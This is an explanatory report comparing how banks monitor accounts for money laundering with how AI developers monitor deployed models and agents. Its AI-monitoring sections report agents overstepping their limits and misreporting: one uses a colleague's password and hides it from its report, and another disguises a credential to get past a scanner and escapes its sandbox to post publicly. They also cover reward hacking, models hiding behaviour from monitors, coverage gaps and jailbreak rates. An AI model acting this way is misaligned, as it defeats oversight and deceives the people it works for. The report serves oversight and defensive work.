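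In April 2026, US supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version keeps ongoing monitoring and suggests additional analysis when a bank puts a model to a new use, but it drops the annual review and lets the timing depend on the model and how often it changes. It also states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. PYMNTS's *Banks Can't Outsource Judgment to Algorithms*, a trade-press article, presents the revision as part of a move from periodic reviews to continuous oversight. The article describes the direction fairly but makes the guidance sound more demanding than it is.

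The revision also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC's guide for examiners, published on November 4, 2026, partly fills this gap. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, and that validation may need adapting for models that a supplier updates continuously. The guide creates no new requirements, so it does not oblige banks to make these assessments.

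### What triggers a new evaluation at AI companies

AI companies' published safety frameworks also cover when to test again, but they have often tied this to growth in a model's abilities. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 framework added a different kind of trigger: a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the change makes the earlier assessment out of date.

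Compute-based triggers suit the main purpose of these frameworks, which is to check whether a model has become able to help cause a catastrophe. The new instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour would not have set them off, because editing a prompt uses no training compute. The GPT-4o update probably also used too little compute to do so. OpenAI's trigger comes closer to covering such changes, but someone still has to judge which changes are significant, and OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle.

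Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, and some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company could test more often than its framework requires.

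The wording of a developer's commitment to retest has started to matter legally. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to test again "as appropriate" is hard to break because it doesn't specify when testing is required.

### A list of triggers for one agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails, look up orders and issue refunds of up to $100. The shop rents the model from a developer and has built 2,000 test cases, including dishonest claims and emails meant to give the agent new instructions. The table lists possible triggers, with invented but plausible estimates of the staff time involved.

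| Trigger | What the shop does | Cost per year | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Runs all the cases; staff read 100 replies | 6 times × 3 days | Changes in tone, accuracy or readiness to pay |
| The text sent to the model changes for any reason | Runs 200 cases automatically, many of them hostile | 50 times × 1 hour | Instructions with unexpected effects, or old ones that return |
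| The shop fine-tunes the model | Runs all the cases, plus extra requests the agent should refuse | 2 times × 3 days | Refusals that the training weakened |
| The agent gets a new tool, memory or a higher refund limit | Writes new cases and tries them on a copy of the order system | 3 times × 8 days | Harmful actions that were impossible before |
| The shop opens in a new country | Local staff write cases and read early conversations | 2 times × 5 days | Requests and misunderstandings the old cases lacked |
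| Someone publishes an attack, or refunds look odd | Tries the attack and variations on it | 12 times × 1 day | Tricks that work on this agent |
| A new quarter begins | Runs all the cases again | 4 times × 2 days | Changes that nobody recorded |

This adds up to about 84 working days a year, or nearly 40 percent of one employee's time. If the shop ran the full three-day test after every change to the instructions, the total would rise to about 228 days, more than one person can work in a year. A quick automatic test is therefore a sensible compromise, as long as it includes the hostile emails, since polite ones would be unlikely to expose a fault like Grok's.

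The check for new tools and permissions costs more than any other single check, but it may also be the best value. If the agent issues up to 500 refunds a day, a limit of $100 per refund caps the daily loss at $50,000. Raising the limit to $1,000 raises that cap to $500,000, and eight days of testing costs little by comparison.

These checks would still miss some problems. A thief who discovers a trick and uses it sparingly might never produce an odd pattern of refunds. The 2,000 cases might also miss a fault that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's tests did, and the shop would then depend on the staff who read the 100 replies to notice it. The shop should decide in advance whether their misgivings are enough to stop an update, because the test results may look good and there will be pressure to release it.

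The shop also needs to know when the developer updates the model. If the developer offers fixed, dated versions, the shop can keep using the one it tested until it has checked the next. Otherwise, the shop may not learn of an update until a customer complains.

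## How banks monitor accounts

Banks can't rely on complaints to detect money laundering, because a customer who is laundering money has no reason to complain. Large banks typically use transaction monitoring, in which software compares account activity with rules or statistical models and raises an alert when something looks unusual. Staff review each alert for an innocent explanation and, if they can't find one, decide whether to tell the authorities.

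Suppose a bakery has told its bank to expect a few thousand dollars in cash each week. In March 2026 it deposits $9,400 in cash on Monday the 2nd, $8,800 on Wednesday and $9,600 on Friday.

### Why the amounts matter

A US bank must report every cash transaction of more than $10,000, as FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2021) explains. Depositing a large sum is legal, and the report accuses nobody. Some customers still want to avoid it, so they break the cash into smaller deposits. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money is clean. FinCEN gives the example of a man who gets $15,000 in cash for his truck, deposits $7,500 in the morning and takes the other $7,500 to a different bank employee later that day. He could go to prison for up to five years. (The trick shouldn't even work, because the duty to report covers a customer's total cash deposits for the day.)

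Structuring can involve any amount, any number of days and more than one bank, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators. Transactions count as structuring when their purpose is to evade the report. Software can detect that the bakery made three deposits just under $10,000, but finding out why takes an investigation.

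### From deposit to alert

The monitoring system takes its data from the bank's core processing system, which records deposits, withdrawals, transfers and cash machine transactions. If some type of transaction never reaches the monitoring system, no rule can catch it. The system also has to link related accounts. If the bakery alternates its deposits between two accounts, the bank has to group the deposits by name or tax number to see the pattern.

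The bank then sorts its customers into segments, because $9,000 in cash is ordinary for a supermarket but strange for a dentist. It may apply one rule to all retail customers and a more specific one to those whose wages are paid in. It can also compare customers with their own past or with similar customers. The FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, another part of the US examiners' manual, warns against using the past alone. A check-cashing business should be withdrawing cash to pay the people who bring in checks, so one that has always deposited large amounts of cash would look normal by its own history but very odd compared with its competitors.

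Within each segment, the bank sets rules and thresholds. A simple rule for small food businesses might be:

1. Each day, take the customer's cash deposits from the last 15 days, across all accounts.
2. Keep the deposits of at least $7,000 and no more than $10,000.
3. Raise an alert if there are three or more and they total at least $25,000.

The $7,000 floor and the 15-day window come from sample filters in the manual, and the other numbers are invented. Friday's deposit is the bakery's third and brings the total to $27,800, so the system raises an alert. A cruder rule that flagged only more than $10,000 in one day would have missed all three deposits. FFIEC gives almost exactly this mistake as its example of a gap banks should look for before turning on a filter.

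A careful criminal could evade the better rule too, by depositing $6,900 at a time, using three banks, or depositing money orders bought elsewhere. The FFIEC lists signs of suspicious money orders, such as consecutive serial numbers and matching handwriting, but a rule about cash would not detect them. Banks therefore run many rules at once, based largely on methods that criminals have used before.

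Some cases start without an alert from the software. A teller may find a customer's behaviour odd, or a grand jury may demand an account's records. The demand alone doesn't oblige the bank to report the customer, but it should prompt the bank to review the account.

### From alert to decision

An analyst makes the first review, comparing the deposits with what the bank knows about the customer. Many alerts end here. The bakery, for example, might have run a stall at a week-long festival where most people paid in cash. Under FinCEN's 2025 guidance, deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank also needs reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the rules.

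Suppose the analyst finds no festival and passes the case to an investigator, who can search the account history, the due diligence file and the news. The bakery's card sales and flour payments haven't changed. The bakery sends the extra cash to a company abroad within two days of each deposit. A teller remembers the owner asking how much cash a customer could deposit without paperwork. Each fact might have an innocent explanation, but together they are good grounds for suspicion.

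The investigator doesn't have to find out where the cash came from or prove a crime, because that is law enforcement's job. The investigator writes up the findings and usually sends them to a person or committee who makes the final decision on whether to report. The FFIEC calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment". Its examiners concentrate on whether the bank has a sound process and follows it. They should not criticise a bank that followed its process and decided against reporting, unless the failure to report was significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

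If the bank files a report, it has to explain in its own words why the activity is suspicious. The bank can attach a spreadsheet of the bakery's deposits, but not in place of the explanation, because an investigator couldn't learn about the flour or the owner's question from the amounts alone.

### The rules for reporting

The legal duty is set out in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. A bank must file a SAR when transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

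- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to hide that it does.
- The customer designed the transactions to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements, as in structuring.
- The transactions have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The bakery's deposits meet the second condition and probably the third. The bank may also report smaller amounts voluntarily. Banking regulators separately require it to report crimes by its own insiders, whatever the amount. The thresholds may soon change. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed raising them and taking into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

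The bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has not identified a suspect by then, it can take up to 30 more days to look for one. In urgent cases, such as an ongoing money laundering scheme, it must also call law enforcement immediately.

FFIEC explains that the 30 days start when the bank has reviewed the activity and has reason to consider it suspicious, not at the time of the alert. If the investigator reaches that point on March 18, the bank has until April 17 to file, six weeks after the alert. The review has no fixed time limit and only has to be finished within a "reasonable period of time". A bank with a large backlog of alerts could therefore leave a case unread for weeks and still file within 30 days of the review.

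The bank must not tell the bakery about the report or disclose anything that would reveal it. If the owner sues and demands a copy, the bank has to refuse and notify FinCEN. It may share the report with law enforcement and its supervisors, and within its own corporate group for certain purposes. It has to keep the report and supporting documents for five years.

In return, the law protects the bank and its staff from civil liability for making the report and for not telling the customer. The protection also covers voluntary reports on smaller sums. Without it, a bank might hesitate to report a valuable customer who could sue if the suspicion was wrong.

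### What happens to the account

Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) doesn't freeze or close the account. The bank decides whether to keep the customer, and the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) expects it to have criteria for closing an account after repeated reports. Law enforcement may want an account to stay open, perhaps to see where the money goes. The bank should then ask for a written request that gives the purpose and duration, but it still decides whether to keep the account open.

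In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to read this as a duty to separately review every reported customer. The October 2025 guidance says that banks have no such duty and can rely on their ordinary monitoring, provided it is reasonably designed to catch and report suspicious activity.

Banks can still follow the old schedule, which counts from the day they detected the suspicious facts. They file the first report by day 30, wait for the 90-day period to end on day 120, and file a second report by day 150 if the activity has continued. For the bakery, the second report would be due by August 15, more than five months after the first deposit.

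The guidance also says that banks don't have to document a decision not to report, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to. This saves work on harmless alerts, but it leaves less evidence for anyone who later checks whether the bank was closing cases too readily. The 2025 guidance doesn't change the underlying law.

### Tuning the thresholds

The $25,000 line in the example is a guess, and one way for the bank to test it is to sample cases on either side. Staff might review 50 customers whose deposits totalled between $25,000 and $27,500, and another 50 with totals between $22,500 and $25,000. If they find five suspicious cases above the line and none below it, the line seems reasonable. If suspicious cases are as common below the line as above it, the bank should lower it. If there are none on either side, the bank may be able to raise the line and spare its analysts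 some work.

The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, published in August 2026, points out two weaknesses of such sampling. Samples tend to be small because analysts have little spare time. By the rule of three, finding no suspicious cases among 50 customers still allows a true rate of up to 6 percent. If 2,000 customers a year fall just below the line, 120 cases could be missed. Analysts also often review sampled cases more quickly than real alerts, for instance without contacting the customer, so they may clear a customer whom a full investigation would not.

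A more basic weakness is that samples near the line can only show whether the line is in the right place. Neither sample will include the launderer who deposits $6,900 at a time, or twenty people who each deposit $2,000 for the same gang, because the rule ignores deposits under $7,000. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, similarly argues in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* (2024) that lowering an existing threshold by 10 percent or so is unlikely to teach a bank much, and that banks should use these tests to try entirely different methods of detection.

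A bank could instead sample customers at random, but suspicious ones are so rare that it would need a very large sample to find many. It takes less work to review the reports that began with a teller or another member of staff, since each may be a case that the software missed. US examiners choose some accounts, often higher-risk ones, read two or three months of statements, and check whether the bank's system flagged the activity they find unusual. This can reveal a missing rule as well as a badly placed threshold.

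Staffing also affects where banks set their thresholds. The Dutch Banking Association lists the capacity of investigation teams as one consideration, alongside the bank's risk appetite and regulators' expectations. Under the FFIEC's stricter procedures for examiners, a bank should not set the volume of alerts solely to fit its existing staff. Otherwise it could clear its backlog by raising the threshold to produce fewer alerts.

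### What machine learning changes

A rule usually covers one kind of behaviour, such as cash deposits, while a machine-learning model can combine many. Banks train such a model on inputs and labels from past cases, according to the Dutch Banking Association, which draws on its members' experience.

The model's inputs, called features, are measurements such as the amount of cash deposited in the last month, the number of round sums, or transfers to high-risk countries. Some features, such as regular payments to government agencies, point towards innocence. The model can also use information about the customer, including news reports of wrongdoing.

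The labels mark which past cases the model should treat as suspicious. A bank might use cases that an analyst escalated, cases that led to a SAR, or customers it eventually dropped. The association says there is "no gold standard", and that even dropping a customer is not necessarily a more accurate label than an analyst's first concern.

The model learns from these which combinations of features tend to go with a suspicious label. Cash deposits just under the limit and transfers abroad might each be weak evidence, but a customer who makes both could get a high score. The model might therefore catch a version of the bakery that deposited $6,900 at a time.

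Banks use such models in two main ways. A triage model scores the alerts that rules have already raised, and the bank automatically closes the low-scoring ones. An alert-generating model scores every customer in its scope and raises its own alerts, so it can find cases that no rule would have flagged. Some banks use a single model for many kinds of crime, which spots combinations well but makes it hard to tell how well the bank is covering each kind. Others build a small model for each kind, which gives more control but can miss links between different crimes.

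Both approaches learn from past cases, so they may miss new kinds of crime. Banks can also look for customers who are unlike the others, without using labels. But most unusual customers are innocent, and models that look for them generally raise more false alarms.

The analyst sees which features led to a high score. In one illustration from the Dutch paper, total cash deposits over three months account for 80 percent of an alert and round amounts for 15 percent. The customer doesn't get this explanation, because it could show criminals how to avoid detection.

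People still decide whether to report a customer, but a triage model can close an alert without anyone reading it. Suppose the model closes the 6,000 lowest-scoring of a bank's 10,000 alerts. If 0.5 percent of the closed alerts were suspicious, the bank would miss 30 real cases. Staff check a random sample of closed alerts to reduce this number, but a small sample can easily miss cases this rare. Human review is therefore better at preventing unfounded reports than at preventing missed crimes.

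The Dutch Banking Association says that machine learning can detect crime more accurately, reduce false positives (alerts on harmless activity) and catch complex behaviour that rules miss. These gains are plausible, but its paper gives no figures for them. The paper mentions catching 95 percent of known cases only as an example of a target.

### Learning the bank's old habits

A model trained on past suspicious activity reports (SARs) learns to predict whether the bank would have filed a report, not whether the customer was laundering money. If the bank rarely looked for some kind of crime, its records contain few examples of it, and the model learns to treat that behaviour as harmless.

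Suppose 200 of a bank's customers are money launderers. Half are shopkeepers who split up cash deposits to avoid reporting requirements, and the bank's rules have caught 60 of them. The other half are students who let a gang move small transfers through their accounts, and the bank has caught only two. In its records, the bank labels these 62 launderers suspicious and the other 138 harmless.

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags. A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would seem to have a detection rate of 100 percent, but its true rate would be 31 percent overall and only 2 percent for the students. The bank couldn't discover this by testing the model on more of its old records, because those records contain the same mistakes. A triage model's training data is even narrower, since it includes only cases that the old rules flagged.

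The same thing can happen with prejudice. If analysts used to examine foreign customers more closely, they probably found more to report about them. A model trained on those reports learns to flag similar customers, analysts file more reports, and those reports help train the next model. The Dutch Banking Association recommends measuring whether some groups get disproportionately many alerts or false positives, although a bank may not hold the personal data it needs to do so.

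Past reports also vary in quality. Banks sometimes file to protect themselves from criticism, even when the evidence is thin. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* therefore advises banks to rate their old reports before training a model on them, so that it learns from the best ones. This should help, but a bank that does the rating itself still relies on its own judgement of what counts as suspicious. Feedback from law enforcement would be a better guide, where banks can get it. The first Wolfsberg statement also suggests adding cases that came from staff or from law enforcement demands, because those can include crimes that the old software missed.

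For the same reason, the group rejects the principle of "no SAR left behind", under which a new system must catch everything that the old one led the bank to report. A bank that insists on this will tend to rebuild its old system. But a bank could also use the group's argument to excuse a model that misses real crimes. As a reasonable safeguard, the Dutch paper suggests sorting the missed cases by type of crime and checking that no single type accounts for too many.

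### Looking beyond transactions

The Wolfsberg Group argues that banks should monitor more than transactions, because a payment often makes sense only alongside other facts about the customer. These facts include a company's ownership, the devices and internet addresses people use to log in, and the connections between customers.

Suppose the 20 people who each deposit $2,000 all manage their accounts from the same phone. Each deposit looks ordinary and no rule about amounts would connect them, but the shared phone suggests that one person controls all 20 accounts. Information beyond the deposits themselves can also clear an innocent customer. If a public register shows that the bakery's owner has just bought the café next door, the extra cash is much less surprising.

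The group also wants banks to update customer segments as behaviour changes. Banks often sort customers by facts collected when the account opened, such as the type of business, and these go out of date. A bakery that now makes most of its money from catering should be compared with other caterers.

The case for wider monitoring is strong in principle, but the Wolfsberg statements don't include trials showing how many more crimes it catches. The group's members also stand to benefit from some of its other recommendations, such as lighter checks on new models and permission to drop rules that rarely produce useful results. But the group advises banks to keep testing whatever they stop monitoring, in case the risk was real.

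Wider monitoring also means collecting more information about customers who have done nothing wrong. The Wolfsberg Group lists customers' verified social media accounts as a possible source. The Dutch Banking Association recommends removing features that don't improve a model, partly to limit how much personal data the bank processes. By that standard, a bank should stop checking which phones its customers use unless this helps it find cases like the 20 linked accounts.

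## How AI developers monitor deployed models

An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can record the user's request, every action the model took and, often, the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. This is far more than a bank can record. A bank can see that a customer sent $9,000 abroad, but it has to work out why. The hard part for the developer is reading its records quickly enough to act on them.

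Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to speed up a slow program overnight. The agent needs data that it doesn't have permission to open, so it finds a colleague's password in an old file and uses it to copy the data. It then reports only that the program now runs twice as fast. Whether anyone catches the unauthorized access depends on what the company logs, what it screens, who reviews the results and who can step in.

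OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes how the company monitors its internal agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. Probes check the model's internal activity, and a second model reviews what the agent did. An investigative agent looks into anything worrying, a wider automated investigation follows, and people then respond to the results.

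OpenAI had a reason to monitor its own staff's agents first. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* explains that some of these agents could access the code of their own safeguards and, in theory, influence how the company trains later models. After a public release, the company also has to deal with people who misuse the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore treats internal and external use as separate stages with separate protections.

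### What the developer logs

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work, including the instructions, the commands the agent ran, their results and the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning). The trajectory of the overnight job would show the agent using the password, even though its final report does not mention it.

These records are enormous. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to examine. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged a million tokens, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years. The investigators had AI models do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Even then, they were not sure they could trust what the models told them, according to Hall and Thompson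 (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

A monitor also can't check logs it never receives. An engineer might run an agent through a custom setup that nobody has connected to the monitor. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that, before late July 2026, 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents through one interface was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2 percent of internal traffic from its coding tool, Codex.

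A monitor's coverage is the share of activity that passes through it, and it cannot flag harmful events outside that share. If a monitor covers 90 percent of activity and flags 80 percent of the harmful events in that activity, it flags 72 percent of all harmful events, assuming harm is equally common in the other 10 percent. Harm could be more common there, since unmonitored activity may come from unusual setups that also have weaker restrictions.

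### What the developer screens

While a model produces text, it represents its work so far as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Researchers use labelled examples to choose weights that tend to give a high score when the model is misbehaving and a low score otherwise. For example, suppose a model has only three activations, which at some moment are 2, −1 and 0.5. If the weights are 1.5, 0 and 2, and b is −3, the score is 3 + 0 + 1 − 3 = 1. With a threshold of zero, the probe raises a flag.

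Real probes use thousands of activations, but they require very little computation compared with the model itself, which performs billions of calculations for each token. OpenAI can therefore run its probes on every token a model generates, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

Probes are appealing because they don't depend on what the model writes. It may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid representing its deception internally, even if its output shows no sign of it. An early Anthropic study, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, tested this idea on models deliberately trained to misbehave in certain situations. It built the probes from small sets of examples that contained nothing specific to those models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reported a clear internal signal that accompanies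 reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that can detect this signal in real time.

A probe produces only a number, though, which may be hard to interpret. The number might rise when the overnight agent uses the stolen password, but also when another agent is properly testing a login page. Telling them apart requires knowing what the engineer asked for and what the agent had permission to do. The reviewing model is meant to do this by reading the agent's work in context. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI study (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that using a language model as a monitor is now common. The monitor may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

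The reviewer needs to see more than one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. When a scanner blocked its attempt to access other systems' private solutions to a problem, the model disguised a login credential so the scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but the model had openly written that it was trying to get round the scanner.

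In another case, staff told the same model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the monitor on the kinds of failure that had prompted it to build one.

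The later stages can follow up on what the reviewer finds. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's automated investigators look for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. For the overnight job, an investigative agent might check whether the engineer was allowed to access the data. A wider investigation might then search for other sessions in which agents used the same password.

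### How many known incidents the monitor catches

OpenAI tested its system on records of past incidents. The system flagged 79.6 percent of the incidents as urgent, 90.3 percent for security review and 91.4 percent for misalignment review. It could give the same incident more than one flag.

These percentages would fit a set of 93 incidents. If so, the system flagged 74 as urgent, and at least 11 of the other 19 still went to misalignment review. Most of the incidents not flagged as urgent would therefore have reached someone eventually, though perhaps too late to prevent the damage. With so few incidents, the 79.6 percent figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

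The result depended heavily on which model did the reviewing. The best model flagged 79.6 percent of the incidents as urgent, another flagged 63.4 percent, and another only 20.4 percent. OpenAI cautions that it had tuned the prompts, so part of the gap may come from instructions that suited one model better than another. A company that switched to a cheaper reviewer without adjusting anything else could lose most of its urgent alerts, and the drop would look like a sudden improvement in how its agents behave. The monitor therefore needs retesting after a change as much as the monitored model does.

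The set contains only misbehaviour that someone noticed, so missing an unknown kind cannot lower the monitor's score. OpenAI also uses simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitor. Simulated attacks can include things that have never happened, but only if the testers think of them.

### Why OpenAI samples unflagged activity

OpenAI also reviews a random 5 percent of the activity that its system has not flagged. This is one of the few ways to find failures that the staff did not expect and the probes were not designed to detect.

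Suppose the system has missed k harmful events. Each has a 95 percent chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them stay out is 0.95^k. The chance of sampling at least one is therefore:

1 − 0.95^k

If a developer reviews a random 5 percent of the interactions its monitor did not flag, the chance of finding a single missed event is 5 percent. The chance of finding at least one is about 51 percent if the monitor missed 14 events, and about 90 percent if it missed 45. Sampling is therefore useful for discovering that a monitor keeps missing something, but it is unlikely to catch a single disaster.

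The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful event it reviews. If it recognises only four in five, the chance of discovering at least one of 14 falls from 51 percent to about 44 percent. The chance could be even lower, because events the system has already missed may be harder to recognise than most.

AI reviewers can review far larger random samples than a bank's analysts could. A 5 percent sample of a million unflagged sessions is 50,000 sessions. If the reviewers find no harmful sessions in the sample, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the harmful share at 0.006 percent, or about 60 sessions in the million. If they find three, the best estimate is also about 60, but the developer has three real examples to learn from.

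### Who reviews alerts and who can stop an agent

People review very few sessions. OpenAI's earlier monitoring system, which used GPT-5.4 as the reviewer, screened tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts and none to alerts at the highest level, according to AI News. That is at most about one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions.

Under rules OpenAI announced before releasing its Astra model, a high-priority alert immediately pages the company's security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, they must pause the activity.

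At OpenAI, the agent stops unless someone can show that it is harmless, whereas a bank account usually stays open unless the bank decides to close it. Pausing an agent usually does much less harm than freezing an innocent customer's wages, so a developer can act on weaker evidence. Agents also work fast, and one that takes an action every ten seconds would take 180 more before the half hour was up.

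The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model can pause a session and alert the user without waiting for a security team. The user then reviews what happened and can let the work continue. This is quick, and the user often knows best what the task required, but the user also wants the task finished. An engineer whose program now runs twice as fast may be inclined to excuse the password incident, just as a bank's sales staff may be inclined to believe a profitable customer. For serious alerts, it makes sense to give the decision to someone with no stake in the job.

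OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory whenever models at or above a certain level of capability use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. An agent can also do damage during training or testing, before anyone has decided to release it.

If a developer trains a model to avoid whatever the monitor flags, the model might learn to behave better, or it might learn to hide its behaviour from the monitor, and the number of alerts would fall in both cases. One aim of OpenAI's monitoring work is to avoid this problem. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training, but it then gives up an obvious way to correct the faults it finds.

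The reviewer may also share the faults of the agent it reviews, particularly if both are versions of the same model. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies and that developers often build them from their own internal models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and check, among other things, whether the monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent running out of control, and can themselves be trusted. Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Having several different models read the same session would also help, if they don't all make the same mistakes.

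Reviewing may become harder as models improve. Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. This gives developers a reason not to rely on monitoring alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains the limits of monitoring, fixed tests and adversarial auditing, in which auditors search for bad behaviour.

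When reviewers confirm that something went wrong, developers can use the case to write new tests, train the model further or publish an account of what happened. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) describes how the company tracks and investigates such cases. OpenAI published the framework with six reports on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months.

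### Watching users for misuse

After release, a developer also has to watch for users who want the model to do harm. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a paper on classifiers for this purpose, programs that sort requests or replies into harmless and dangerous. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares the two. Both papers use a cascade, in which a probe that needs little compute checks all the traffic and passes anything doubtful to a language model for a closer look.

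Screening exchanges with a probe first can save a great deal of money. If it costs one cent to check an exchange with a language model, checking 100 million exchanges a day costs $1 million. If a probe passes on only 1 percent of them, the daily cost falls to $10,000 plus the small cost of the probe. But the language model can't catch dangerous exchanges that the probe doesn't pass on. If the probe catches 95 percent of dangerous exchanges and the language model recognises 95 percent of those, together they catch about 90 percent.

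Anthropic's classifier examines the user's message together with the model's reply, whereas Google DeepMind's examines only the input. Someone who asks how a disease spreads may be a nurse or may be planning to harm people, and the reply shows whether the model revealed anything dangerous. But checking only the input lets the system act before the model starts to reply.

The companies also targeted different dangers. Anthropic applied its probes to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and got strong results when testers attacked the system. Google DeepMind focused on cyberattacks, which are harder to classify because a security engineer checking a company's defences may ask the same questions as a criminal. Known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, still succeeded more than 1 percent of the time against every method in Google DeepMind's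 paper.

A success rate of 1 percent would give an attacker about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. However, the developer could detect most of the failed attempts. A developer that checks only single exchanges would block dozens of requests and then miss the one that worked. If it also counts the blocked requests on each account, it can suspend the user long before the hundredth attempt.

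### Finding patterns across conversations

Some problems become visible only when a developer compares many conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system for this called Clio. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. Staff see the groups but not the conversations, and the system drops groups that are too small because they might identify someone. Anthropic reported that Clio had helped it find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines through requests that would each have looked like ordinary marketing on their own.

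Protecting small groups can also hide an attack by a single person, because it would form a very small group. Clio is therefore better suited to finding common kinds of misuse than rare and dangerous ones.

Developers can also search ordinary conversations for the model's mistakes. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for ChatGPT users who became more upset or discouraged during a conversation, then consider whether ChatGPT had done something wrong to cause it. The judges saw only conversations from users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

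In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete single cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows and didn't suggest a backup. The user ran it and lost everything. A reviewer who read only the request and the code could easily have missed the fault, but the user's reaction made it obvious.

The method also found a possible scam. A user wanted help rewriting a message that pressed someone for a gift card, and ChatGPT first advised against asking for money, then agreed. The judges flagged the conversation only because the user sounded distressed, so a calm scammer would not have drawn their attention this way. Sheahan describes the discovery as fortunate.

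A search that starts from users' worsening moods would also miss people who are harmed but content. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o pleased many of its users, so such a search might have found little wrong with it. The judges did sometimes find problems that users seemed not to notice, but only in conversations where the user's mood had already worsened. The search also takes place afterwards, so it can help later users but not someone who has already lost data.

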